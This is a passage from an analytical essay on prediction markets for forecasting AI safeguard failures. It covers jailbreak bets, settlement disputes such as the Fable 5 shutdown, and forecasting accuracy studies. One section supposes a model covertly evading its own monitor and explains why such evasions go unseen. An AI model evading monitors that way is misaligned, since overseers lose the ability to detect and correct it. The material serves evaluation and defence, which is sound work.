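Rao and colleagues designed a related market, Bugmark, for open-source software. In their example, a user named Adam wants a bug fixed within two weeks. He pays $160 for 200 contracts that pay $1 each if the bug remains unfixed. Beth, a programmer, pays $40 for the 200 opposite contracts and starts work. If she fixes the bug, she collects $200, a gain of $160. If she doesn't, Adam collects the $200 and gains $40.

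The 20-cent price of Beth's contracts was a payment for work, with a deposit from Beth in case she failed to deliver. It doesn't mean the bug had a 20 percent chance of being fixed, because Adam was hoping to lose his bet. *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software* (Rao, Link and colleagues, 2018) points out that a Bugmark contract has a few participants who can influence the outcome, whereas prediction markets usually have many who can't.

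The same contract can pay for the discovery of a flaw. If Heron's developer bought "survives" at 80 cents and a tester bought "broken" at 20, the tester would profit by breaking Heron, so the bet would work as a bounty. Other traders who thought a break more likely than 20 percent would normally buy "broken" and push its price up. But if few people were trading, the price could stay at 20 cents, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that Heron was safe.

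Bugmark also lets programmers earn money for partial work. If Beth realises halfway through that she lacks the right expertise, she can submit what she has and sell her contracts to another programmer, Charles, for $80. She makes $40 whether or not Charles finishes. This might also be useful to a tester who had got answers to four of a bounty's eight questions, although sharing a partial jailbreak is riskier than sharing a partial repair.

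Rao and colleagues built a prototype, ran a simulation, and reported that the software worked and could support future experiments. This is evidence that such a market is technically possible, but it doesn't show whether real developers and users would trade in it or how good the prices would be.

### Why none of them grew

The most likely explanation is that few people have a reason to trade. A company that uses a product loses money when an attack hits its own systems, which may not happen when a researcher finds a flaw in the product. Insurance pays for the actual loss, so it usually suits the company better. Vendors have little desire to sponsor a market that puts a public price on their own failure. Researchers have the knowledge to trade, but they can win little in a market with few other traders, and they may face the threats from employers that worried Pandey and Snekkenes.

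Legal uncertainty made this worse. Operators who wanted large sums of real money in the market had to consider financial regulation, and using play money to avoid it meant losing all the hedgers. Public bets on jailbreaks now exist, but they developed on general prediction sites, not from these designs.

AI developers could be better sponsors than software companies were. A developer that must make a safety case before release and already pays bounties might spend a few thousand dollars on a forecast, even if nobody used the market to hedge. With an automated market maker, it would know in advance the most it could have to pay.

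### Contracts for an AI safeguard

The market maker's formula extends to any number of outcomes, so a sponsor could split the Heron contract by class of attack. Suppose the contracts concern the first universal jailbreak that the judge confirms by June 30:

| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| A fixed attack, which does not adapt to the model's replies | 5 cents |
| An adaptive attack | 16 cents |
| A fault in the software around the model | 4 cents |
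| Any other class | 5 cents |
| No confirmed universal jailbreak | 70 cents |

The prices add up to $1, and the first four add up to 30 cents, which gives the same 30 percent chance of a break as before. If a break comes, the chance that the attack is adaptive is 16/30, or 53 percent, so the developer might spend more of its time on adaptive attacks. The 5-cent price for "any other class" is a rough estimate of the chance that an unlisted kind of attack will break the safeguard, which tests against existing attacks cannot provide.

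But the 5 cents for a fixed attack reflects only the chance that a fixed attack succeeds first. If an adaptive attack succeeds in April, the fixed-attack contract pays nothing, even if a fixed attack succeeds in May. To learn whether each class would succeed at all, a developer would need a separate yes-or-no contract for each. Those prices could add up to more than 30 cents because several contracts could pay.

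If all five outcomes open at 20 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 5, or $1,609 when b is $1,000. If the market opens at the prices in the table, the sponsor could lose more on an unlikely outcome, such as 1,000 × ln(1/0.05), or about $2,996, on a confirmed break from the "other" class, which opens at 5 cents.

Cost bands work in a similar way. Suppose one contract pays if somebody breaks Heron by June 30 for at most $1,000, another if somebody does it for at most $20,000, and a third if somebody does it at any cost. If they trade at 6, 18 and 30 cents, traders see a 6 percent chance that the cheapest confirmed break costs no more than $1,000, a 12 percent chance that it costs between $1,000 and $20,000, and a 12 percent chance that it costs more.

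Pandey and Snekkenes describe two other kinds of contract that a sponsor could use to estimate the cost of a break. An index contract pays in proportion to a number, so its price estimates the average. A spread contract is an even-money bet on whether the number will exceed a cutoff, and the cutoff at which the two sides balance estimates the median. The average would be a poor guide for a safeguard. If a break is equally likely to cost $50 or $200,000, the average is about $100,000, which would reassure a developer despite the even chance that the safeguard can be broken for $50.

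All these contracts would settle according to what one successful attacker spent, and a lucky attacker can spend far less than the expected cost that Schechter defined. The judge would also have to trust the attacker's own account of how many hours and how much computing the attack took.

A funded trial would avoid most of this. The contract could pay if a named team, given $20,000 of time and computing, breaks Heron in a test the judge supervises. Its price would estimate the chance of success at a known level of effort, which an open-ended contract can't provide. If this contract traded at 60 cents while the ordinary "broken" contract stayed at 30, traders would probably think Heron was fairly weak but expect few capable people to attack it and report what they found.

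Such trials are expensive, so a sponsor could run them on one model in ten, chosen at random, and refund the bets on the other nine. Traders would then be betting on what would happen if the trial took place. Hanson showed that only the logarithmic rule allows such conditional bets without changing the market's probability that the condition is met, which here means that the trial takes place.

A cheaper kind of contract compares two systems. One commenter on Shostack's post suggested betting on which system would fall first at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. A developer could similarly sponsor a bet on whether Heron or a rival model would be broken first. The price of such a bet depends less on how many people are attacking AI models in general, but still depends on which of the two models they prefer to attack.

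A sponsor could even combine three classes of attack, three cost bands and four monthly deadlines, making 37 outcomes including "no break". If b were $1,000 and every outcome opened at the same price, the sponsor would lose at most about $3,611. Covering that loss would be easier than finding traders who could distinguish the chances of a cheap adaptive attack in April from those of an expensive one in May. With only a few specialists trading, most of the 37 prices would stay close to where the sponsor set them.

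## Existing bets on jailbreaks, and who decides the outcome

Existing bets on jailbreaks are much simpler than a contract with 37 outcomes. Most are on Manifold, where traders use play money (written Ṁ) and the person who writes a question usually decides how it settles. Polymarket uses real money, but its contracts on the Fable 5 shutdown were about when the model would return, not whether anyone had broken its safeguards.

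### What people have bet on

Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024) had 95 traders and a deadline at the end of that year. Manifold's *By March, will >10 agent on moltbook be jailbroken* (2026) concerned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For a yes, the agents also had to share sensitive information. Manifold's *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* belongs to a set named after the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. It covers models that anyone can download and has a separate deadline each January from 2026 to 2030.

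More markets opened when Fable 5 went offline. Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) had 370 traders by June 14, two days after the shutdown. Manifold ran a play-money version, *Will the public officially be able to access Fable 5 again*, with a July 31 deadline.

The other two big forecasting sites offer less. Metaculus, which runs probability polls, has a question from the user sandman (2025), *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, but it is about tests for dangerous capabilities, which is only a related subject. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has no well-known contract on jailbreaks.

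| Question | Site | Participants | Amount traded | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks "solved in principle" by end of 2024 | Manifold | 95 | Ṁ17,000 | 4% in mid-December 2024 |
| More than ten Moltbook agents jailbroken by March 2026 | Manifold | 14 | Ṁ248 | 65% in February 2026 |
| Open-weight model that withstands jailbreaks | Manifold | 7 | Ṁ116 | 22% by January 2026, 51% by 2027, 83% by 2030 |
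| Fable 5 back for US customers | Polymarket | 370 | $53,000 by June 14 | 41% on June 24, for a return by June 30 |
| Fable 5 back for the public by July 31 | Manifold | 28 | Ṁ3,500 | 78% in mid-June |
| Frontier model released in 2029 without outside evaluation | Metaculus | 49 | None | 60% |

Polymarket's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) stood at 41 percent six days before the deadline. Access returned on July 1, a day too late, so the forecast earns a log score of 0.24. Manifold's 78 percent forecast of a return by the end of July scores 0.64. Polymarket's traders did worse closer to the event. A contract on the suspension, due to settle on July 3, traded at about 24 cents on June 30 and 99 cents on July 1, according to data from Polymarket (2026), so most traders evidently learned of the model's return from the announcement.

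All of these scores measure how well people predicted what a company and a government would do. Only a handful of questions are about jailbreaks themselves, and one of those stays open until 2030. Testing whether contracts priced at 30 cents pay out 30 percent of the time rather than 50 percent would take roughly 40 settled contracts at that price, so nobody can yet say whether jailbreak markets are accurate.

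### How the wording fails

John David Pressman based the question on whether jailbreaks would be solved on a prediction by Davidad, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Pressman promised to settle it as Yes if, before the end of 2024, three people of Davidad's standing said publicly that they believed jailbreaks had been solved in principle. Pressman would judge who had that standing, and his nine examples included Davidad and himself.

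The price therefore reflected the chance that three experts would say in time that there was a solution. If traders thought there was a 10 percent chance of a solution, and a 40 percent chance that three experts would then say so in time, the price would be 4 percent. An outsider could easily have mistaken that 4 percent for the chance of a solution.

Traders soon found gaps in the definition of "solved". Pressman meant that a company could put a dangerous model behind an API, the channel through which other programs use it, and reliably expect users not to extract the dangerous capabilities. One trader, Charles Foster, asked whether a company could meet this standard by banning anyone who tried. Others pointed out that a model could resist jailbreaks by being useless. One model that had survived a jailbreaking contest reportedly refused to explain how to grow roses. Pressman agreed that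 the model had to be one a lab would be willing to deploy, but by then people had been betting for months.

Foster also noticed that two of the possible judges, Pressman and Davidad, held Yes shares and so stood to gain from a Yes verdict. Another possible judge had wanted to bet on No but stayed out of the market to avoid a conflict of interest. Pressman offered to sell the shares, and promised to write a full blog post defending any Yes verdict that relied on Pressman's own endorsement. Foster kept betting on No as a sign of trust. Pressman's main defence was that nobody would lie under their real name for such a trivial sum, which is reasonable for play money but would be less reassuring in a market with $1 million at stake.

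The open-weight question's criteria conflict. To qualify, a model must have been out for a while without any research paper showing how to break it, and people must "generally agree" that breaking it is hard. But the question also lists Linux and Chrome as meeting this standard, and researchers regularly publish attacks on both. The price of 83 percent by 2030 also looks far too high. As Davies explains, attackers who can change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can remove its guardrails, and anyone can change the weights of an open model. Only Ṁ116 had been traded, so nobody had much reason to correct the price.

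On the Moltbook question, traders disagreed about whether a leak counts as a jailbreak if nobody attacked the agent. An account that described itself as a team of three Moltbook agents had bought Yes at 57 percent. It reported that agents were posting passwords and server details in public threads, sometimes without adversarial prompting. It argued that ten such cases would be easy to find, but ten deliberate exploits would be much harder. It also cited a news report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent, which is a fault in the platform and arguably not a jailbreak.

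When another user asked for the leaked passwords as proof, the account refused, because sharing them would do more harm. Jailbreaks are hard to prove publicly for the same reason, since the best evidence is a working method and a dangerous answer, which no one should post in a comment thread. A judge who cannot see the evidence has to trust the person making the claim, who in this case had money on the outcome.

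A loose definition can also make a bet too easy. Traders on Manifold bet on whether Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, would jailbreak GPT-5 on launch day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that they took several hours to arrive at "obviously yes". OpenAI had red-teamed GPT-5 for about 5,000 hours, but at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it within a day of release, according to SC Media.

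### The dispute over Fable 5

The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 led to a dispute between a government and Anthropic over the same ambiguity. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after releasing the model. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described one potential jailbreak, only verbally. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes running a script that queried the model once a minute and lost access at 9:59 that evening.

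The administration held that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the administration as attributing the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". It adds that the order came after Anthropic had failed to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately.

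Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak. It said the demonstration had found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and said she was not being paid for her opinion. Willison records that Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. In her view, they had asked the model to repair code and test the repairs, which is ordinary defensive work, and the model had done what it should.

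Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could produce that demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is strong evidence that the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the technique was a jailbreak. When Anthropic announced the model's return on June 30, it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and described the Amazon finding as a method of bypassing Fable 5's.

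In an earlier, smaller dispute just after the launch, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. That definition is much narrower than the one Anthropic used on June 30.

### One contract under three definitions

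Suppose someone had sold a contract on June 9 that read "Fable 5 will be jailbroken by 30 June".

If the rules had accepted any bypass described in credible reports, the contract would have paid Yes within days. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that people had quickly got around the model's restriction on cyberattacks, and a judge could have cited many similar headlines. Moussouris's objection would probably not have mattered, because the outcome would have depended on what reporters wrote.

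If the rules had required an official US finding, the contract would most likely have ended in a dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publicly disclose its order. Holders of Yes could have pointed to officials' remarks in the press, and holders of No to the lack of a published document. The end of the controls would not have helped either side. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence. The government could have changed its mind about the jailbreak, or it could have been satisfied by the new classifier.

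If the rule had required a universal jailbreak, the contract would have resolved to No, because Anthropic reported on June 30 that nobody had found one. Even that outcome would have depended on the judge, since the workaround would have been close to universal if it had opened the model's full cyber abilities, as the administration believed.

The No would also have been weaker evidence than it looked. The public could use Fable 5 for only about three and a half of the contract's 21 days. If the chance of a universal jailbreak was 30 percent over 21 days of public access, and the risk was the same each day, the chance over three and a half days was only about 6 percent. Expert testers kept working on the model after the shutdown, but most potential attackers could not. Hall similarly called 0DIN's count of 11 working jailbreaks a minimum, because the suspension had interrupted the testing.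 A well-written contract would refund all bets if the developer withdrew the model.

Now suppose that the contract gives no definition, and that a trader puts the chance of Yes at 98 percent under the press rule, 30 percent under the official rule and 5 percent under the universal rule. If the judge is equally likely to apply each rule, the contract is worth 44 cents. If a comment from the judge then convinces the trader that the press rule is twice as likely as the other two combined, the value rises to 71 cents, even though the safeguard is no weaker or stronger than before.

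Polymarket's traders avoided the problem by betting on the consequences. The rules for the model's return required public access, so the return of Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on June 26 did not count. Polymarket's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* (2026) accepted written public statements by President Trump, including social media posts, and excluded leaks and unnamed sources. Such contracts are fairly easy to settle, but their prices are mostly forecasts of politics. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough to bring the models back.

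### Severity and version

A contract could instead settle on the 0-to-4 severity scale that Anthropic has drafted. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of the other scores. The Amazon technique would probably have got level 0, since other public models could do the same work. A contract that paid only at level 3 or above would then have settled as No without any argument over the word "jailbreak".

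Under the draft scale, assessors may raise the calculated level at their discretion but never lower it, so traders would have to guess how assessors will use that discretion. The level also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. It would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but today it would get level 0 because every scanner detects it. Unless the rules of a six-month contract fixed a date for the comparison, a safeguard could seem to improve only because rival models had caught up.

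CNAS proposes four different criteria. Two of them, breadth and ease of spread, are similar to Anthropic's, but CNAS also asks whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a long conversation or throughout a long task that the model carries out alone. The same finding could get different ratings on the two scales, so a contract has to specify which scale it uses. The companies behind Anthropic's framework also hope to agree on a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

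Even with an agreed definition, the contract has to specify which version of the model counts. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber capabilities "within hours" in pre-release testing. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public launch. Someone who had bet that GPT-5.6 would suffer a universal jailbreak could reasonably have demanded payment, but the other side could reasonably have replied that the public never had access to the broken version.

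### Evasions that nobody sees

A contract on monitor evasion is much harder to settle than one on jailbreaking, because a successful evasion raises no alarm. The contract can pay only if somebody later discovers the evasion and discloses it in time. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that someone, or the model itself, seriously evades the monitor on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, by June 30, and a 25 percent chance that such an evasion becomes public by then. A contract that pays $1 is then worth 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 cents, even though the chance of an evasion is 40 percent.

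The price can also move in the wrong direction. If Heron's developer improves the monitor and hires auditors, the chance of an evasion might fall to 30 percent while the chance of disclosure rises to 60 percent. The contract would then be worth 18 cents, making Heron look almost twice as dangerous even though it had become safer. A developer could also lower the price by dismissing its investigators, without preventing any evasions.

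Outside evaluators have found gaps in one lab's internal monitoring, so a lack of recorded incidents is not good evidence that nothing got past it. Jailbreaks can also go unseen, because an attacker who finds a good one may keep it private. But many jailbreakers want credit or a reward, which gives them a reason to disclose what they find. A model that evades its monitor will not usually report itself, and often only the developer has the logs needed to find out what happened.

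Allowing more time for discovery would help. Suppose an evasion takes place at the end of March and has a 10 percent chance of becoming public in each later month. The chance that it is public by the end of June is 27 percent, and settling the contract a year later would raise that to 79 percent. However, traders would have to leave their money in the market for the extra year, and about one such evasion in five would still be undiscovered at settlement.

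The rules would need one deadline for the event and a later one for its confirmation. Value the Markets' *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute* describes what can happen otherwise. MicroStrategy said that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, and a trader who had bet on a sale expected to win. Polymarket refused to count the sale because the confirmation arrived outside the contract's time limit.

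### Better ways to settle a contract

A sponsor could settle a jailbreak contract with a fixed set of 20 secret requests. Anyone who claims to have a jailbreak would send it privately to a tester, who would try it on each request. The contract would pay if at least 15 of the answers met a written standard. Companies' bounties use different thresholds, so the sponsor would have to choose one before trading starts.

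Luck can strongly affect the result when the test set is small. If a method works on 70 percent of all such requests, it has about a 42 percent chance of succeeding on at least 15 out of 20. With 200 requests and a threshold of 150 successes, the chance falls to about 7 percent. Graders can also misjudge individual answers, which matters most for methods close to the threshold. The requests have to stay secret from the developer too, because it could otherwise block those 20 without changing the rest of the safeguard.

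The tester would also need continued access to the version people had bet on. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, so a test in July would have produced a very different result from the same test in June.

A named referee could handle cases that a test set does not cover, and could examine dangerous evidence without publishing it. CNAS recommends that two American bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, run a permanent process for handling reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide what to make public. A betting contract could pay out based on the severity rating.

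The contract should name a specific office, because "the US government" may not have a single view. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on Fable 5, but Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, which is part of that department, tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The referee should hold no shares in the outcome, unlike Pressman and Davidad, and the rules should state what happens if the referee never gives a verdict.

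For monitors, planted test cases would remove much of the uncertainty about unseen failures. The referee has testers carry out perhaps 200 harmless imitations of harmful behaviour at random times, without warning the staff who run the monitor. The referee knows about every case, so it can count the ones the monitor missed. If the monitor misses 16, its miss rate is 8 percent, and a contract that pays if the miss rate is above 5 percent settles as Yes.

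The developer could also use the miss rate to estimate how many real evasions the monitor has missed. If the monitor misses 8 percent of incidents and has flagged 12 real ones, there were probably about 13 in all, so it has missed one. But real attackers may hide better than the testers. If the monitor catches only half of their attempts, there were 24 incidents and it has missed 12. The referee would therefore want skilled attackers to design the imitations, and would have to keep them out of the market.

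## How accurate crowds have been on security and technical questions

Too few jailbreak markets have settled to show whether their prices are accurate, so the best evidence comes from forecasts of other security and technical events. A 2008 post on Shostack + Friends Blog proposed experiments with security prediction markets, complaining that there was plenty of theorizing and no data. Since then, researchers have tested public forecasters, security experts, intelligence analysts and AI systems.

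### The White Hat tournament

*Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes a direct test of whether a public crowd can forecast security events. The tournament ran on Metaculus from 2022 until June 1, 2023. Participants stated probabilities instead of trading contracts. Metaculus combined their answers into a community prediction, which was the median, and a weighted prediction, which gave more influence to people with good records and corrected for their usual errors.

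Of the 43 questions, 31 were yes-or-no, six asked for a number or a date, and six had no clear answer. Participants predicted, for example, whether a cyberattack on the 2022 men's World Cup would succeed and whether anyone would breach a popular online identity service.

| Questions | Forecast | Log score, White Hat | Log score, all of Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Community | 0.43 | 0.29 |
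| Yes-or-no | Weighted | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Numerical | Community | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Numerical | Weighted | 0.75 | 1.44 |

On the yes-or-no questions, both forecasts did much better than they usually do on the site. A forecaster who always assigned 67 percent probability to the correct answer would score 0.43, and one who always assigned it 78 percent would score 0.64. The crowd leaned towards the correct answer on 28 of the 31 questions.

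Numerical questions use a different scale, on which a forecast that treats every answer as equally likely scores 0 and a perfect one scores about 6. The crowd's average score on these was about half its usual level, but that average covers only five questions. Few people answered the more technical questions, as Brooks and Rosenzweig had feared two years earlier.

Six of the 43 questions had unclear answers, which is 14 percent, although Brooks and colleagues give the share as 18 percent. The share for other Metaculus questions was about 8 percent. Several questions failed because a company stopped publishing the statistic needed to settle them. Microsoft, for instance, had reported the average price of a ransomware kit in earlier years, and the organisers expected it to do so again. A contract that settled on a developer's published bounty results could also fail if the developer stopped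 publishing them.

### Always saying 10 percent

Thirty of the 31 yes-or-no questions resolved No. Someone who knew nothing about security and answered 10 percent every time would have scored 0.85 on each of those 30 and −2.32 on the other. The average is (30 × 0.85 − 2.32) / 31, or about 0.75, which is better than either crowd forecast.

The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd. Metaculus scored 32 questions as yes-or-no, because the answer to one numerical question fell outside the permitted range. If the constant forecaster had also given 10 percent to that outcome, its average would drop to 0.65, about level with the weighted forecast. Metaculus also averaged each score over the life of the question, including the early weeks, when more could still happen and fewer people had answered, so the crowd's final forecasts were probably better than its average ones.

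A more serious objection is that the 10 percent figure was chosen in hindsight. Without hindsight, a forecaster could have used the site's base rate as the constant. Metaculus reports that about 70 percent of the questions on its main feed resolve No. Answering 30 percent to every White Hat question would have scored 0.45, about the same as the community's 0.43.

That is a poor result for the community, which normally beats the base rate comfortably. If 30 percent of a set of questions resolve Yes, forecasting 30 percent on every question scores only 0.12, while the community averages 0.29 across the site. The median forecaster therefore seems to know something about the particular case on ordinary questions. The White Hat scores show no sign of such knowledge. The weighted forecast did better, but forecasting 18 percent on every question would have matched it.

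Brooks and colleagues suspected that the high scores came from the many questions about dramatic events that did not happen. Their answer to whether prediction markets can help cybersecurity was a tentative "maybe". They also noted that a forecast grounded in the base rate can be useful in an industry full of hype. For example, a manager who thought a catastrophic attack had a 50% chance of happening would have learned that the crowd considered it less likely.

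The tournament could not test whether the crowd would foresee an attack, because the only question that resolved Yes was whether the US government would claim that a Russian disinformation campaign had tried to influence the 2022 midterm elections. Accuracy on questions about rare events may show only that the forecasters knew the events were rare.

### When most of the answers are yes

The base rate is the opposite for AI safeguards, since outside experts have broken most of the systems they have attacked for long enough. In one large competition that ML Safety Newsletter describes, ten attacks per goal got most models to carry out nearly all the harmful requests. Suppose a tournament asks whether each of 20 new models will ever suffer a jailbreak, and 19 do. A forecaster who says 90 percent for every model will score 0.69, higher than the weighted White Hat crowd, without looking at any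 of the models.

To learn something from a forecast, a sponsor should ask about time or cost and set the threshold so that the answer is uncertain. If attackers defeat the safeguards of about half of comparable models within 30 days of release, the sponsor can ask whether they will defeat those of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, in the same time. The best constant forecast is then 50 percent, which scores 0. A crowd that averaged a score of 0.2 on 50 such questions would have shown that it can tell strong safeguards from weak ones. For cost, the sponsor can set a spending limit within which attackers would defeat the safeguards of about half of comparable models.

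No one has run that tournament. Forecasters in it would have to predict time and cost, and the White Hat crowd's weak results on numerical questions are a reason to doubt they would do well, but five questions are too few to be sure.

### What security experts add

Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks*, asked specialists to estimate how often attackers would succeed in using a software flaw to run their own code on someone else's machine. They varied the protective measures across 24 scenarios, 16 targeting servers and eight targeting users' computers. They combined the answers using Cooke's classical method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. The expected success rate ranged from 15 to 67 percent for servers and from 43 to 67 percent for users' computers.

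The estimates give a defender an idea of which protections matter most, but the study did not compare them with real attacks. Two of the same researchers later attempted 1,223 attacks with ready-made exploits, chosen using an automated vulnerability scan (Holm and Sommestad, 2017, *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*). Eight attempts succeeded, or 0.7 percent, and all eight used the same exploit.

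The lowest expert estimate was more than 20 times as high as that. The experts were not necessarily wrong, because the conditions may have been different. Holm and Sommestad concluded that novices fail at server attacks because they cannot adapt an exploit to its target, which a skilled attacker can do. But the gap shows that a "success rate" means little until somebody specifies who is attacking and with what, and this is also true of forecasts about jailbreaks.

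In *Networked Computer Security Experiment with prizes*, Bilar (2011) asked security specialists about time, which is closer to what an AI developer needs. The specialists were invited to join a prediction market with 48 questions about a small computer network, including how long a professional with five years' experience would need to exploit a particular flaw in the web server. Participants spread their bets over seven possible answers to each question. One group could log in to a working copy of the network, and the other had only a written description of it.

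Bilar's team wanted to know whether access made the time estimates more accurate. If it did not, a company could get useful forecasts by circulating a description, which is much cheaper and safer than letting people into its systems. AI developers could likewise describe an unreleased safeguard to forecasters without giving them the model. The team does not appear to have published its results.

Security experience may also not help much with forecasts in general. *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*, a master's thesis by Chenette, used 20 surveys to compare security professionals with other information technology staff. It found no support for the claim that the professionals' predictions were distinct. This does not prove that there is no difference, and professionals could still be better at narrow questions about a system they have tested. But if the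 two groups give much the same answers, a sponsor gains little by restricting a market to people with security jobs.

### A market against written intelligence reports

The organisers of the White Hat tournament had no expert forecasts to compare with the crowd's, but a study of intelligence analysis did. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by professional analysts and posted them as questions on a prediction market inside a group of intelligence agencies. The market used points instead of money and had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom traded often.

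The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so Stastny and Lehner asked five other experienced analysts to read them and infer a percentage. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, the readers' figures differed by 50 percentage points or more. A developer that writes "we are fairly confident in this safeguard" in a safety case should expect similar disagreement about what the phrase means.

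The market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average, and the reports' by 0.416, where a forecast of 70 percent is off by 0.3 if the event happens. The traders had newer information, since the questions were posted at least 13 days after each report, but the method of forecasting seems to explain most of the market's lead. That lead was smaller for questions posted long after the report, and when the readers updated the reports' forecasts for current events, the error fell only to 0.394.

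Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who answered 0 percent every time would have had an average error of 0.18, much smaller than the market's. But average error favors extreme forecasts too much. The Brier score, which squares each error before averaging, is fairer. A perfect score is 0, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. If we treat every forecast as the midpoint of its 20-point band, the market scores about 0.14, a constant forecast of the 18 percent base rate scores 0.15, and the reports score 0.22. The market clearly beat the reports but was hardly better than the base rate, which nobody knew beforehand.

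Unlike the White Hat scores, these figures are good evidence that the crowd could tell likely events from unlikely ones. All six events that the market priced above 80 percent happened, and only one of the 33 priced below 20 percent did. The market's mistakes were mostly in between. Only four of the 15 events priced between 60 and 80 percent happened, or 27 percent. Someone who knew about this tendency could have made a much better forecast by lowering the middle prices. Both this crowd and the White Hat crowd overestimated how much would happen.

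### Forecasting an opponent

Unlike most of the events in these studies, attacks on a safeguard depend on an opponent trying to defeat whoever is using the forecast. In *Do Prediction Markets Aid Defenders In A Weak-Link Contest?*, Deck, Hao and Porter (2015) used a laboratory game to test whether a market helps against such an opponent.

In each round an attacker secretly divided five tokens between two targets, A and B, and a defender then divided six. Whoever placed more tokens on a target won it, with ties going to the defender, but the defender had to win both targets to win the round. A defender who knows the attacker's choice can always win by matching it, while one with no information should win a third of the time if both sides play as well as they can.

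Twelve pairs played without a market, and another twelve played with a market of five traders. Each trader saw where one of the attacker's tokens had gone, so together they knew where every token was. They traded a share that paid 20 cents for each token on A, so it was worth 60 cents if A had three tokens. The defender watched the trading for two minutes and then chose.

Defenders won 35 percent of rounds without a market and 40 percent with one, a difference small enough that it could easily be luck. The prices were only weakly informative. Shares that were truly worth 100 cents closed only about 18 cents higher, on average, than shares worth nothing. When many traders were still offering to buy at the close, the share tended to be worth more than its price, but defenders paid attention only to the price.

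The market did help when the attacker put everything on one target, because all five traders then saw the same thing. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a market in which every specialist has noticed the same new class of attack. The students in the experiment were not security experts and had only two minutes. But together the traders had perfect information, which is far more than anyone will have about the next jailbreak, and the defenders still gained at most five percentage points.

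### Choosing the crowd and the question

Who is in a crowd seems to affect its accuracy more than whether it trades in a market or answers a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used data from a four-season geopolitical forecasting competition whose organisers picked out the most accurate 2 percent of participants each season. Small crowds of these elite forecasters were more accurate than ordinary crowds three times as large, both in markets and in polls. Markets and polls were about equally accurate. The paper also reviews earlier work, which found that education, professional standing and fame had little to do with who forecast well.

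They also ran a randomised comparison of two kinds of market, with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets with Hanson's automated market maker were more accurate than those that matched buyers with sellers, especially on questions with few traders. A market on a single safeguard would probably have few traders, so this result supports Hanson's design fairly directly.

The choice of question also matters. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites 2015 work by Dreber and colleagues as evidence that markets can correctly predict yes-or-no outcomes in different fields. Participants in their markets bet on whether repeat experiments would confirm published research. Scientists ran the experiments anyway, so getting an answer did not depend on someone happening to look for it. The funded trials described earlier would have the same advantage.

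### Forecasts of AI progress

Anyone forecasting how long a safeguard will last also has to judge how fast AI will improve, because attackers and defenders both use it. Epoch AI examined how 421 people did on a survey about AI progress in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

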